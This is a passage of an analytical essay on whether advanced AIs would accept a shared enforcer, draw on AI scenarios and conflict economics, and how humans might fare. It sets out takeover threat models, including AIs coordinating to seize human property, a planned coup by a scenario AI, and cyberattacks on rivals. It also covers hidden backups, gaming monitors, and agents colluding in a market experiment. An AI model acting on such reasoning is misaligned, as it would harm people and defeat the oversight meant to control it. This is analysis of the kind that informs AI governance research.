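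The two stories are not independent reasons to expect something like Consensus-1, because the later story's author took the idea from *AI 2027* after other endings ran into problems. The author could not say whether this reflected a fact about the world or a lack of imagination. The author also thought the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, but let it hold largely because that was easier to work out. Kokotajlo found the quick treaty a bit too optimistic, though similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

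### Why trade might not protect humans

Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs would leave humans in peace as long as trade with them was worth more than an attack. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans would have too little to offer to be worth including in trade or treaties. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, trade with humans matters a great deal at first because the new robot factories depend on supplies from the human economy. Later, the robot economy makes its own supplies and needs more than humans could provide. The few people who still trade with it do jobs like collecting old equipment for scrap. Kokotajlo also said in an interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (Rodriguez, 2025), that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans".

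Salib and Goldstein rightly point out that human work can have some value even if AIs are better at every task. But this shows only that both sides do better by trading than by leaving each other alone. An AI may still gain more by robbing people than by trading with them, and human work may earn too little to live on. Suppose an AI can run a copy of itself to do an hour of clerical work for five cents. Nobody would pay a person more than that for the same hour, so someone who worked ten hours a day would earn at most 50 cents. If an AI could make $5 a day from the land and energy that keep that person alive, it would gain at least ten times as much by seizing them as by hiring the person. Trade would protect the person only if the AI would lose enough from the seizure to cancel out the extra gain, which again depends on whether anyone would punish it.

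Humans would have the most to offer early on, and could demand guarantees while AIs still needed them. But nothing would hold AIs to a promise to keep trading once they no longer needed human goods, which is Fearon's commitment problem. An enforcer could solve this problem between AIs, but humans would have to trust an enforcer whose design they could not check.

### What the view depends on

The view depends on the clear line between AIs and humans that Grace feared. The line is easy to see, but alliances might not follow it. Germany and Britain, for example, fought each other in two world wars, and both sought allies far from Europe. Similarly, an AI that heard about a plot against humans might expose it for a reward, which humans could promise through courts they are committed to upholding. The plotters would already be lying to humans and breaking the law, so their partners would have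 reason to doubt them too.

Defenders of the view reply that humans probably wouldn't offer any AI a large share of all future resources, while its fellow plotters might. Humans might also be unable to tell whether an AI that informed on the plot was honest. And the plotters wouldn't have to rely on promises if each kept enough power to deter betrayal. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay loyal to each other because neither can seize power alone.

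Inspection might limit the deal to minds that can verify one another's designs, which would exclude weaker AIs along with humans. A few of the most capable AIs could then make an order that leaves out most AIs, and those AIs would have their own reason to resist it. This would support Assadi's argument, but only if the excluded AIs were strong enough to do real damage.

The view also applies only once humans are too weak to switch off AIs, just as the mice in the imaginary city could not switch off its residents. For now, people still can. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but decides against it because humans could probably still shut it down. Humans might lose that ability well before AIs surpass them as far as humans surpass mice. Kokotajlo believes that the conquistadors had only slightly better technology and strategy than the empires they defeated.

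To leave humans out, AIs would have to coordinate better than humans do, though not perfectly. European powers shut other peoples out of their agreements even though they never achieved lasting peace among themselves. AIs would only have to agree that human property was free to take, and to limit any fighting over it enough that taking it was still worthwhile. But if their ability to coordinate improves slowly, they may spend years relying on human courts and contracts because they have nothing better. Assadi thinks that by then they would be stuck with human law, while Yudkowsky and Soares would expect them to replace it as soon as humans could no longer defend it.

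## The view that power would stay divided, with rules supplied by humans or by protocols

Hanson and Assadi expect AIs to inherit human law, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to replace it with an order of their own. Other writers expect or prefer that AIs never create a single enforcer. Some think many AIs would keep one another in check. Others want people to put AI agents under enforceable rules now, before the agents are strong enough to build an enforcer themselves.

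### When one AI could defeat the rest

In a draft paper called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligent AI or several would shape the future. Their simplest model has two AIs that both seek power. The first to become capable enough prepares an attack that would permanently disable the second, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The first AI wins if

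attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI's development trails the first's. Suppose the lag is 15 days and a defence takes 3. The second AI is then safe after 18 days, so an attack that takes 30 days to prepare comes too late. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, the second AI has no chance.

This favours the attacker, because the defender starts late and has to catch up. Attacks may also be quicker to prepare than defences, at least when both sides spend little. If each side finds one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, and the attacker needs only one that the defender missed. In one of the paper's examples, someone who expects the lag to last months, and attacks and defences to take days, should put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more.

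The simple model therefore gives more support to a single winner than to lasting rivalry. Rivalry becomes more likely when there are many AIs and none knows which is ahead. An AI that might be behind could be destroyed while it was still preparing its attack, so it has more reason to defend itself first. An attacker would also have to split its resources and defeat every rival. If it had a 90% chance of defeating each of ten rivals and the outcomes were independent, it would have only a 35% chance of defeating all ten. The outcomes might not be independent, because rivals running similar software would share the same flaws.

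Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would be safer with many rival AIs than with a single winner. If each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner has a 10% chance of being friendly, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will side with humans. Humans could also join coalitions, as small states do. But if companies all train their AIs in similar ways, nearly all of the AIs might turn out friendly, or almost none. The friendly tenth would also need enough power to stop the rest from making a deal at humans' expense.

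Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a long war between AIs could make humans a "civilian casualty". If such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble on a single AI, but they tentatively judge that rivalry is still the better option. Their models assume that AIs cannot bargain their way out of conflict, partly because of the commitment problem that Fearon described. This assumption makes a long war harder to dismiss. It also rules out a shared enforcer created by treaty, so we can't use the models to judge whether rivals would create one.

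### Coalitions against a leader

An AI that could beat any one of its rivals might still lose to several at once. Suppose a leader has 30% of all power and five others have 14% each. The leader is stronger than any two of them together, but weaker than any three. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that such coalitions would probably prevent any AI from taking over.

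Millidge compares this to strategy games such as Civilization. When one person plays against the computer, a small lead brings more land, people and technology, until victory is inevitable. When several people play one another, the weaker players expect this and unite against the leader. The players usually end up in two nearly equal blocs that fight for the rest of the game. Millidge thinks European powers began to limit one another in this way around the 17th and 18th centuries.

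To escape a coalition, an AI would have to pull far ahead before one formed. Its capabilities would have to double in much less time than its nearest rival needed to catch up. Millidge is inclined to doubt that this would happen in a close race. At the start of 2026, training a new model commonly took three to six months, and research seemed to bring diminishing returns. The leader would also have to turn its intelligence into power within months. A cyberattack on rival laboratories might be fast enough, but winning political power or buying up all the computer chips would probably take too long.

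Millidge considers how this balance of power might break down. Even a lead of a few months could compound if AIs grew very quickly. Large human organisations lose efficiency because their members communicate poorly and pursue their own interests, but a very large AI might have neither problem. Millidge replies that rivals could still contain the leader unless growth were extremely fast, and that they would have longer to do so if returns diminished at any point. They would also need to know who the leader was. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's models, uncertainty about who is ahead discourages attacks, but it could also let a strong AI hide until it was too late to form a coalition.

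AIs could also end the stalemate by agreement. In a footnote, Millidge calls dividing the universe among AIs according to their relative power an "obvious equilibrium solution". AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario ends in a similar deal. A division based on power would leave little for powerless humans.

Humans could do badly even if power stayed divided. An AI that puts part of its effort into helping people may grow more slowly than one that puts all its effort into expanding, so competition could gradually replace helpful AIs with indifferent ones. But Millidge sees a major advantage in divided power. If the first powerful AI turned out badly, people could learn from it and build better ones. Well-behaved AIs could contain a rogue AI much as societies contain criminals, as long as attacking was not much easier than defending.

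### Public rules backed by fines

People could build the enforcer themselves instead of relying on a balance of power. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) worry that training cannot guarantee good behaviour, because a capable agent may deceive its testers or join others in a harmful scheme. They propose to control agents from outside by making it unprofitable to break the rules.

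A public file lists the rules, the penalties and the ways an agent can regain good standing. One program monitors the agents' visible behaviour for signs of a violation. Another imposes only the penalties listed in the file and records each step in a permanent log that human regulators can inspect. This deters cheating whatever an agent's goals are, provided that the expected penalty is larger than the gain. If cheating earns $100 and the first program catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty must cost the agent more than $400.

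In a companion paper, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a simulated market. Two AI agents each ran a firm that could make two products and chose how much of each to produce in every round. Prices fell as total output rose. The agents could not talk to each other, but they often divided the market, with each firm specialising in a different product. The researchers scored this collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) in 90 runs under each of three conditions.

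| | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban only | 3.0 | 44% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.8 | 6% |

The written ban made almost no difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Under the third condition, the system first warned a firm, then fined it 35% to 100% of its profits for the round, and could finally suspend it from the market. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, but only 12 suspensions. Collusion fell in all six pairings of models, including those where the two firms used models from different companies.

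The fines may not explain the whole effect. Each round, the agents also received a notice that gave their current status and advised them to produce a mix of products, while agents under the written ban received no such notice. The monitor watched for much the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so agents could have learned to avoid those patterns while still restricting competition in other ways. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds, but say designers can keep testing the rules for loopholes and revising them.

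The result matters for humans because the rules protected consumers, who had no agent in the market. An enforcer can therefore protect outsiders if outsiders write its rules. But the firms had no way to refuse a fine or leave the market. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) notes that earlier designers of institutions for software agents asserted, as a matter of design, that their guarantees did not depend on the agents' inner workings. The experiment offers some evidence for that claim, but only for agents that cannot attack the enforcer.

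Such an enforcer could cover a single market. If many markets had their own enforcers and none ruled all the others, the result would be a *polycentric order*, which has several centres of authority.

### Tying each agent to a legal person

Existing courts could impose the penalties, but they act slowly, usually after the harm is done, and they need someone to hold responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha, Myint and colleagues (November 2026), points out that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for what it does. Some banks have blocked outside agents from customer accounts, partly because there is no agreed standard for who is liable when an agent goes wrong.

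The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would have an independent public registry list each agent as a legal object and link it to at least one legal person (a human or an organisation such as a company). Each agent would carry proof of its authority and a contract that software can read. Before a payment agent sent money, for example, software would check the payment against the contract and the applicable law, and could block it. Revoking an agent's authority would act as a legal kill switch.

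Because courts are slow, AULA uses software to make the routine checks as agents act and leaves disputes to the courts. Blycha and colleagues don't want AI companies to own or run the system, because nobody should be a judge in their own cause. They say that AULA does not solve alignment and that, like existing law, it is based on the assumption that people's interests conflict. They accept that some unlawful acts would get through, as some do under human law, but expect several imperfect safeguards to cover one another's gaps.

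AULA's main power over agents is to exclude them. Blycha and colleagues want organisations to deal only with registered agents in any activity with legal consequences, so an unregistered agent would struggle to do business. AULA would give more protection as a larger share of participants registered, but it would be weak against agents that could copy themselves and get what they needed elsewhere. Simulations to measure how much harm AULA prevents were still running in November 2026.

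The link to a legal person also works only if that person wants to obey the law. *Governance by Design* (2026), which proposes institutions for agents across the internet, warns that some owners will deploy agents to exploit the rules. Its main defences are to expel the agents, confiscate deposits and tie identities to owners so that a banned agent can't return under another name. These measures could deter a dishonest owner, but an AI that had escaped its owner would not care if the owner lost a deposit.

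AULA also conflicts with the advice of Hanson, Grace and Assadi. It treats AIs as property and puts them on a separate register, which draws the clear line between AIs and humans that Grace feared. Because AIs would own nothing under AULA, they would have no stake in its survival, so it would have to rely on controlling them.

### Agents as lawmakers, humans as judges

Agents with different owners may not share a court or a regulator. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose governing them with smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain (a shared record that no single participant can secretly alter). Their design divides power three ways: agents write the rules for particular jobs, software carries them out, and humans judge violations.

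To start a project, an agent needs at least five sponsors for its plan. The agents debate the plan and then vote by ranking the options. Each has one vote, and 60% must take part. Software checks the winning plan against a constitution and turns it into a contract. Agents then bid for the work, and the software chooses between them on price, reputation and skills. The software can freeze an agent that behaves unusually, but a panel of humans decides what happens next. Every agent traces back to a human owner, who can lose a deposit if the agent breaks the rules.

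In Ruan and Zhang's system, agents can change the rules for individual jobs, but only humans can change the constitution, the voting procedure or the way reputations are calculated.

Ruan and Zhang argue that if each agent serves its owner and most owners are reasonable, the agents as a group will serve human interests too. The market experiment is a reason to doubt this, because both agents faithfully pursued profit for their firms and together they harmed consumers. Ruan and Zhang rely on penalties to motivate owners to correct such behaviour. They planned to test the design on 200 agents, 15% of them adversarial, but had no results to report in April 2026.

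Code can also enforce a bad rule perfectly, or apply a good rule to false information. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), which proposes a similar automatic check, concedes that its software can confirm that a trusted source signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. It compares the remaining risk to that of a doctor who follows every procedure to order a prescription for an illegitimate purpose.

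Someone therefore has to govern the code, and *Governance by Design* points out that this is circular, because someone must also design the institutions that make the rules. Ruan and Zhang's answer is the human panel. It needs at least five members, bars anyone whose own agent is involved in a case, limits how often one member can be the sole approver, and can punish a corrupt member by a two-thirds vote. But four special agents mediate between the panel and everyone else. They register participants, run debates, inspect the work and translate approved plans into contracts. Ruan and Zhang assume that these agents are trustworthy and leave the question of what would happen if one were not to future work. They also concede that the system would have no defence if the panel and most of the ordinary agents were compromised.

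## When armed rivals accept a common authority

Ruan, Zhang and the other designers of rules for agents put people in charge from the start. AIs that answered to nobody would have to create an enforcer themselves or submit to one that a stronger rival imposed. Writers on the origin of government have long disagreed about which of these happened in human societies.

### Agreement and conquest

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common power over them live in fear, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with help. *Anarchy Unbound* summarises the argument as saying that conflict replaces cooperation when nothing stops the strong from plundering the weak or the dishonest from cheating the honest. Hobbes's solution was a covenant in which each person promises all the others to obey a sovereign, provided that they do the same. The sovereign promises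 nothing. Hobbes also accepted that a sovereign could arise by conquest, when the losers submit to save their lives, and thought that such a ruler had the same rights.

In Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), nobody plans a government. People hire agencies to protect them, and when the clients of two agencies quarrel, the agencies may fight. If one agency usually wins, the other's clients switch to it. If each wins near its own base, clients move or switch until each agency has its own territory. If the two are evenly matched, they eventually agree on a judge so they can stop fighting. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system, which Nozick called a dominant protective association.

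Governments in Europe seem to have had rougher origins. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared rulers to gangsters who run protection rackets, and thought this comparison fit the past few centuries of European history much better than the idea of a social contract did. Rulers fought for territory, taxed its residents to fund the fighting, and crushed anyone there who could challenge them. They protected those who paid, but often from dangers they had helped create. An AI that sold protection against cyberattacks could likewise be responsible for many of the attacks.

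Carneiro (1970), in *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, also traced states to war, but asked why war produced them only in some places. In the Amazon basin, a defeated village could move to another part of the forest. Desert, mountains and sea surrounded farmers in the narrow valleys of coastal Peru, so the losers stayed and paid tribute. Repeated conquests then joined villages into chiefdoms and chiefdoms into states. Carneiro later proposed a way for simple chiefdoms to form without conquest, so war may not be necessary at every stage. Computer chips could matter to AIs as farmland did to these villages. An agent that can move to computers beyond its rival's reach does not need to submit.

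### What four equal rivals lose

Rivals pay for weapons even if they never use them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, review models in which a party's chance of winning a prize depends on how much it spends on weapons compared with everyone else. Suppose four equal agents contest computing power worth 100, and each wins in proportion to what it spends. An agent that spends *g* can expect

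100 × *g* / (total spending of all four) − *g*.

In equilibrium, each of the four agents spends 18.75 on weapons. If the other three spend 56.25 between them and the fourth spends 18.75, one more unit would raise the fourth's chance of winning by 56.25/75², or one percentage point. That is worth 1, the same as the unit costs, so the agent has no reason to spend more or less. Together the four lose 75. A one-in-four chance of the prize is worth 25 to each agent, which leaves only 6.25 after subtracting what it spent. An agent that disarmed alone would do worse, because it would have no chance of winning.

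When *N* equal rivals compete for a prize, each spends (*N* − 1)/*N*² of its value trying to win it. Two rivals together therefore waste half the prize's value, and ten waste 90%. An enforcer is worth more when there are more rivals, though they may also find it harder to agree on one.

An enforcer that guarantees each of the four agents 25 and divides its cost equally among them is worth having if it costs less than 75 in total. If it costs 20, each agent nets 20 instead of 6.25. An alliance would do the same job only if it could settle disputes among its own members. If the four agents declared themselves a single group and then fought over the prize as before, each would again net 6.25. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version with groups, two rival pairs do slightly better, at about 9.4 per agent, because each agent leaves some of the fighting to its partner. But an agent that deserted its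 partner while the other pair stayed together could expect 25, so the pairs are hard to sustain.

### Why they might still refuse

An agent that expects to win has little reason to accept an equal share. Suppose one of the four can build the same fighting force with a third of the resources. It has a 70% chance of winning and nets 49 on average, while the others net 1 each, so it would reject an enforcer that offered it 25. But fighting still wastes 48. An enforcer that used 12 could give the strong agent 58 and each of the others 10, which all four would prefer to fighting. Armed rivals may therefore accept an unequal order when they would refuse an equal one, and its terms will roughly follow their strength. A party that cannot fight nets nothing from the contest, so the others don't need its consent and can leave it out.

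Wealth affects the bargain differently from strength. In another model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas review, two equally productive agents divide their resources between production and weapons, then fight over everything they produce. If one starts with 60 and the other with 40, each spends 25 on weapons and ends up with 25 on average. If their property were secure, they would keep 60 and 40. The richer agent therefore gains 35 from an enforcer that protects existing holdings, and the poorer one gains 15. By this reasoning, humans, who own nearly everything today, would gain the most from such an enforcer and have the most reason to set it up early.

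Each agent would also rather let the others pay. If three of the four equal agents covered the cost of 20, the fourth would have the same protection and keep its full 25. All four might hold back, hoping to be the one that pays nothing. An enforcer could tax them, but only once it existed. One agent would gain by paying the whole cost itself if that cost fell below 18.75, the difference between the 25 it would receive and the 6.25 it gets from fighting.

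The enforcer might also take the prize. Boix (2014), in *State Building in Historical Perspective*, considers this a basic problem for contract theories of the state, because a ruler with a monopoly of force has little or no reason to keep to the terms. Even so, the four agents might accept a large risk, because fighting leaves them so little. If the enforcer costs 20, each gains on average as long as the chance that it seizes everything is below 55%. They would accept only a much smaller risk if the enforcer might also destroy them.

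Garfinkel and Skaperdas call agreements to disarm a conundrum because the parties give up the weapons they could use to enforce the agreement. They think modern states have partly solved this by spreading power among courts, legislatures and voters, so that anyone who uses force illegally faces opposition from many sides. They also note that long conflicts preceded power-sharing in medieval Genoa, seventeenth-century England and South Africa.

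Genoa once had an enforcer close to what the four agents need. From 1194, its feuding clans hired an outsider, called a podestà, to govern for a year at a time with a small body of soldiers. The economic historian Avner Greif argued that this force was large enough to tip the balance against a clan that attacked another, but too small to seize the city. The clans kept their own fighters, so they did not have to trust the podestà completely. An enforcer for AIs could work the same way if the AIs together remained stronger than the enforcer.

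### When anarchy lasts

Rivals may also carry on without any enforcer. Hirshleifer counted gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and fights over claims in the California gold rush as forms of anarchy. Hirshleifer's model gives the chance that one side wins as

*p*₁ = *F*₁^*m* / (*F*₁^*m* + *F*₂^*m*),

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the two sides' fighting efforts and *m* measures how decisive fighting is. When *m* is low, extra force brings only a small advantage. When it is high, a moderate lead nearly guarantees victory.

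| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with twice the rival's force |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |

In these terms, Hirshleifer's first condition for lasting anarchy is a low *m*. The four-agent example used an *m* of 1. If it were 0.5, each agent would spend half as much and net about 15.6 instead of 6.25, so an enforcer would be less attractive. The agents would accept an enforcer that cost 20 only if the chance that it would rob them was below 17.5%.

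The other condition, enough income to survive, depends partly on the number of rivals. If each agent in the original example needed 10 to keep running, four could not last on 6.25 each, but three could, because each would net about 11.1. If each needed 30, even two could not both survive, and anarchy would break down without producing a shared enforcer, because one agent would be left alone with the prize.

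It can also break down into what Hirshleifer calls *amorphy*, in which nobody defends anything. Fish in the open sea eat what they find and move on, because their food does not stay in one place long enough to guard. Agents that lived on stolen computing time and expected to lose it within hours might be similar. An enforcer could do little for them, because they would have no lasting property to protect.

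Copying could make fights between AIs more decisive or less. An AI that captures a data centre can immediately fill it with copies of itself, without recruiting or training anyone, so one victory strengthens it for the next fight. But a defeated AI with hidden backups can return, so its rival's victory may not be final. Copying also lets an AI survive with few resources, since an inactive copy needs only storage. To keep competing, though, an AI needs chips and electricity.

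Cyberattacks could make fighting very decisive if one flaw let an attacker disable thousands of machines at once. They would be less decisive if rivals ran different software, or if defenders repaired each flaw soon after its first use. Physical attacks on data centres would also threaten survival directly, because they could destroy chips that both sides need and take a long time to replace.

An advantage for defenders favours anarchy. One version of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's contest function gives one side an advantage when forces are equal. Suppose a defender would win 80% of such fights. If *m*, which measures how decisive fighting is, equals 1, an attacker needs four times the defender's force for an even chance. If *m* is 2, it needs only twice as much. A defensive advantage therefore protects AIs less when fighting is more decisive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate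 any of these functions from real conflicts, and nobody yet knows what value of *m* would fit a war between AIs.

The value of *m* also describes only one fight. Papazyan (2026) models families that compete over many generations and can build up power, which improves their odds in later conflicts. In large societies where nothing checks this competition, a few families generally end up with most of the power and resources. Unrestrained rivalry among many AIs might similarly leave a handful that were too strong for the rest to challenge. An agreement among those few would need fewer parties, but it might not cover anyone else.

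### Hidden strength and shifting power

If fighting is wasteful, rational rivals should be able to find a deal they all prefer. Fearon gives two main reasons why they might fail. One is a commitment problem. The other is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it.

Suppose an AI has found a flaw in its rival's software that gives it an 80% chance of winning a war. The rival doesn't know about the flaw and thinks the chances are even. When the AI demands 70% of their shared resources, the rival may think it is bluffing, because a weaker AI would gain by making the same demand. The AI could prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but the rival would then repair it. They may fight even though they would have reached a deal if both had known about the flaw and the rival had been unable to fix it. The same problem could keep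 AIs from agreeing on an enforcer, since an AI that thinks it is stronger than it looks will ask for a larger share.

Some prizes are also hard to divide, such as sole control of a weapons network. Powell (2006) argues that this is another commitment problem rather than a separate reason for war. Two evenly matched AIs could draw lots for the network, which would give each the same chance of winning it as a war would, without the damage. But the loser could still start a war. An authority able to enforce the result would solve this, even though it could not divide the network either.

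Commitment is hardest when power shifts quickly. Suppose two AIs share an income of 100 a month, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner. Each AI values income 10% less for every month it has to wait. One AI is growing weaker but has an even chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 40 a month to it, or 400 in total after discounting. To keep the peace, its rival can offer at most this month's entire 100. After that, the weakening AI can count only on what it could get by fighting next month.

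If its chance of winning falls to 45% by then, fighting next month will be worth 360, or 324 today. Adding the 100 gives 424, so it accepts the offer. If its chance falls to 10%, the total is 172, so it attacks now. In this example, a deal becomes impossible once its chance falls by more than about eight percentage points in a month, even though both AIs know everything about each other.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to countries racing to build superintelligence. It predicts that both obstacles, especially commitment problems, will add significantly to the risk that one country attacks before another succeeds. AIs that improved within weeks could face a worse version of the same problem, because they would need an enforcer more but have less time to set it up. In AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, making the chips for Consensus-1 takes months,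 during which the balance of power among such AIs could change several times.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that long horizons can lead to war as well as peace, because a victory may remove the need to arm ever again. Salib and Goldstein had expected AIs that value the future to prefer endless trade to a single attack. Suppose two equal rivals contest a prize of 100 every year. If they settle but keep arming, each gets 50, spends 25 on arms, and keeps 25 a year. Suppose a war would destroy one year's prize, but the winner would then take the full 100 every year and no longer need weapons. Each rival would lose the 25 it spent on arms in the year of the war, then expect 50 a year on average, from an even chance of 100. The expected totals from war and settlement are equal after three years, and war is ahead from the fourth.

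An enforcer that cost 20 a year would change this, because each rival would then net 40 a year without risking its existence. A rival that cared only about its average income and had an even chance of winning would still do better in the long run by going to war. An enforcer that cost almost nothing would remove that advantage. Rivals that mind the risk of losing everything would accept a more expensive one.

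### Rival sellers of protection

Nozick's route depends on armed agencies that sell protection. *The market for protection and the origin of the state* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2012) compares groups that govern themselves with entrepreneurs who sell protection for profit, such as kings and mafia bosses. Self-government is best for the population but has trouble surviving in the long run, and the typical outcome is several competing lords.

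Lords compete for subjects by fighting, not by charging less as bakers do. Suppose bandits cost a village 50 a year and one lord could keep them away for 10, saving 40. If several lords want the right to tax that village, they may spend all 40 on soldiers to fight one another, and recover the money from the villagers. Konrad and Skaperdas call this the tragedy of coercion. They find that it can leave people as badly off as they would be without a state, or worse off.

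Ordinary security companies behave better because a state can punish them. Skaperdas notes that the guards at Brink's, an American company that transports cash, face lawsuits and prison if they rob their clients. Without that threat, little except social norms would stop them. Nozick's protection agencies would need a similar restraint before the dominant association existed, and the theory of competing lords gives reason to doubt that they would have one. The agencies might also collude instead of fighting.

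AIs that fought for control of weaker agents could reach the same outcome, with each becoming a shared enforcer in its own territory while anarchy continued between territories. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find this pattern in much of recorded history. Strong rulers reduced violence among their subjects but fought neighbouring rulers and rivals for the throne. If the pattern held among AIs, competition would produce several enforcers and no common one. Olson thought subjects do better under a single settled ruler than under several.

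### Evidence from the first states

Two recent studies use differences in geography to test what led people to form governments. In *The Economic Origins of Government* (2023), Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring compare cooperation and extraction as explanations in southern Iraq, where some of the first states arose. Between 5000 BCE and today, the Euphrates and Tigris moved to their present courses in six sudden shifts, according to *The origins of government and the state*, a summary by one of the three researchers. When a river moved away, farmers could no longer water their fields directly and needed canals that no household could dig alone.

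If people form governments to cooperate, states should appear where the river has left. But if rulers form them to extract wealth, states should be less likely there, because dry land yields little to take. Allen and colleagues built a panel of archaeological data to compare the same places before and after rivers shifted. Where a river moved away, people formed states, dug canals and paid tribute. Allen and colleagues conclude that the first governments coordinated extended families to provide public works.

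These farmers faced a shared loss that none of them had caused and that they could repair by working together. The study therefore supports the idea that governments can form by agreement, but it provides less evidence about rivals who mainly want to take from one another. The closest parallel among AIs would be a power grid or network that all of them need and none can maintain alone. Tribute also shows that a government set up for cooperation could still tax its subjects, who may have had little say in how much.

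Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, give more support to extraction. They argue that the type of crop mattered more than the amount of food, whereas the conventional theory holds that farming produced a surplus, which then supported rulers. Farmers harvest cereals all at once and store them, so a tax collector can find and carry off the grain. Cassava and many other roots are much harder to tax because they can stay in the ground until needed and they spoil soon after harvest.

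Using several data sets covering thousands of years, they compare places by how much more productive cereals are there than roots and tubers. This difference depends on soil and climate, so it helps separate the effect of crops on government from the effect of government on crops. They also study the spread of new crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. They find that growing cereals led to more hierarchy, but they find no similar effect from more productive land. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar calls land good for roots and tubers a "curse of plenty" because it prevented states from emerging.

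The studies are compatible. People in southern Iraq had reason to want a government after the river shifted away, and a government could tax them because they grew grain. Together, the studies suggest that an enforcer needs both a purpose and an income it can seize. AIs would depend on computing power and electricity. Large data centres are easy to see and hard to move, so an enforcer could tax them much as a state taxes grain. Small programs scattered over millions of personal devices would be harder to tax, as cassava is.

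### Conditions that favour an enforcer

Some conditions encourage rivals to agree on an enforcer, while others help a single rival impose one. Researchers could look for most of these conditions in trials with AI agents or in how AI companies run their computers.

| Condition | Route it favours | What would show that it holds among AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Arming uses up most of what the rivals compete for. | Agreement | Agents that nobody polices spend most of their computing time on attack, defence and hiding. |
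| No agent expects to win outright, and all judge their chances alike. | Agreement | Agents' private forecasts of a contest match one another and the result. |
| Relative strength changes slowly compared with the time needed to build an enforcer. | Agreement | The gaps between leading AIs barely change over the months that construction would take. |
| Agents need works that none can provide alone. | Agreement | Agents with different goals pay into shared networks or power supplies and obey a common manager. |
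| An enforcer can defeat one agent but not all of them together. | Agreement | Agents fund an enforcer with limited force and can replace it when it breaks the terms. |
| A moderate lead in force usually wins. | Conquest | An agent with twice its rival's computing power wins far more than two-thirds of contests, and losers cannot return from backups. |
| Losers cannot leave. | Conquest | Advanced agents can run only in a limited number of known data centres. |
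| An enforcer can find and seize what agents live on. | Both | Outsiders can locate an agent's computers, measure their use and shut them down. |

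## How far order can be kept without a common authority

Rivals who could agree on an enforcer may not need one. In the early 11th century, Sumhun ben Da'ud, a Tunisian trader staying in Sicily, wrote a distraught letter to a business associate in Egypt. As Faille recounts in a review of a book by Avner Greif, Sumhun had asked the associate to pay two creditors in old Cairo, but the associate hadn't paid them, and the creditors sent letters condemning Sumhun to people all around the Mediterranean. Sumhun complained that the creditors were ruining his reputation, which a trader could not easily do without.

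### Merchants who refused to hire cheats

Sumhun belonged to the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean. They sent goods to agents overseas, who could lie about the sale price and keep the difference. *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Greif, 1989) uses letters from the geniza, a store of old papers in a Cairo synagogue, to argue that the traders formed a coalition. Members hired one another as agents, passed on news of cheating, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated another member.

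A simplified version of Greif's model shows what the refusal adds. Suppose an agent earns a wage *w* each season for as long as he is honest. He could instead steal an amount *a* once, after which his merchant fires him and he earns nothing until someone else hires him. The chance of that is *h* each season, and he values each season's income at *δ* times that of the season before. Honesty pays if

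*w* ≥ *a* × [1 − *δ*(1 − *h*)].

If the agent could steal 100 and *δ* is 0.9, he needs a wage of 100 to stay honest when a cheat is sure to find work next season. He needs only 55 if a cheat has a one-half chance of finding work, and 10 if nobody will ever hire a cheat again.

Merchants also have a reason not to hire an agent who cheated someone else. An agent with a clean record would lose both his job and his reputation by stealing. A known cheat has already lost his reputation, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Hiring someone else is cheaper, unless replacements are hard to find.

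Historians dispute whether the Maghribi traders' coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, say that none of Greif's examples shows one. They find that the Maghribis used the courts to enforce agreements with agents, and that only some of them formed a web of trusted associates, which had no clear membership and did not exclude outsiders. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replies that he had always noted the traders' use of courts, and rejects each of his critics' empirical claims. Greif (2008), in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, had argued earlier from a count of all the available sources that the law played only a marginal role, and that many of his critics' legal cases had nothing to do with trade. Both sides accept that reputation helped enforce agreements, but they disagree about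 how much enforcement depended on courts, so the case can't show that reputation alone is enough.

### A judge without police

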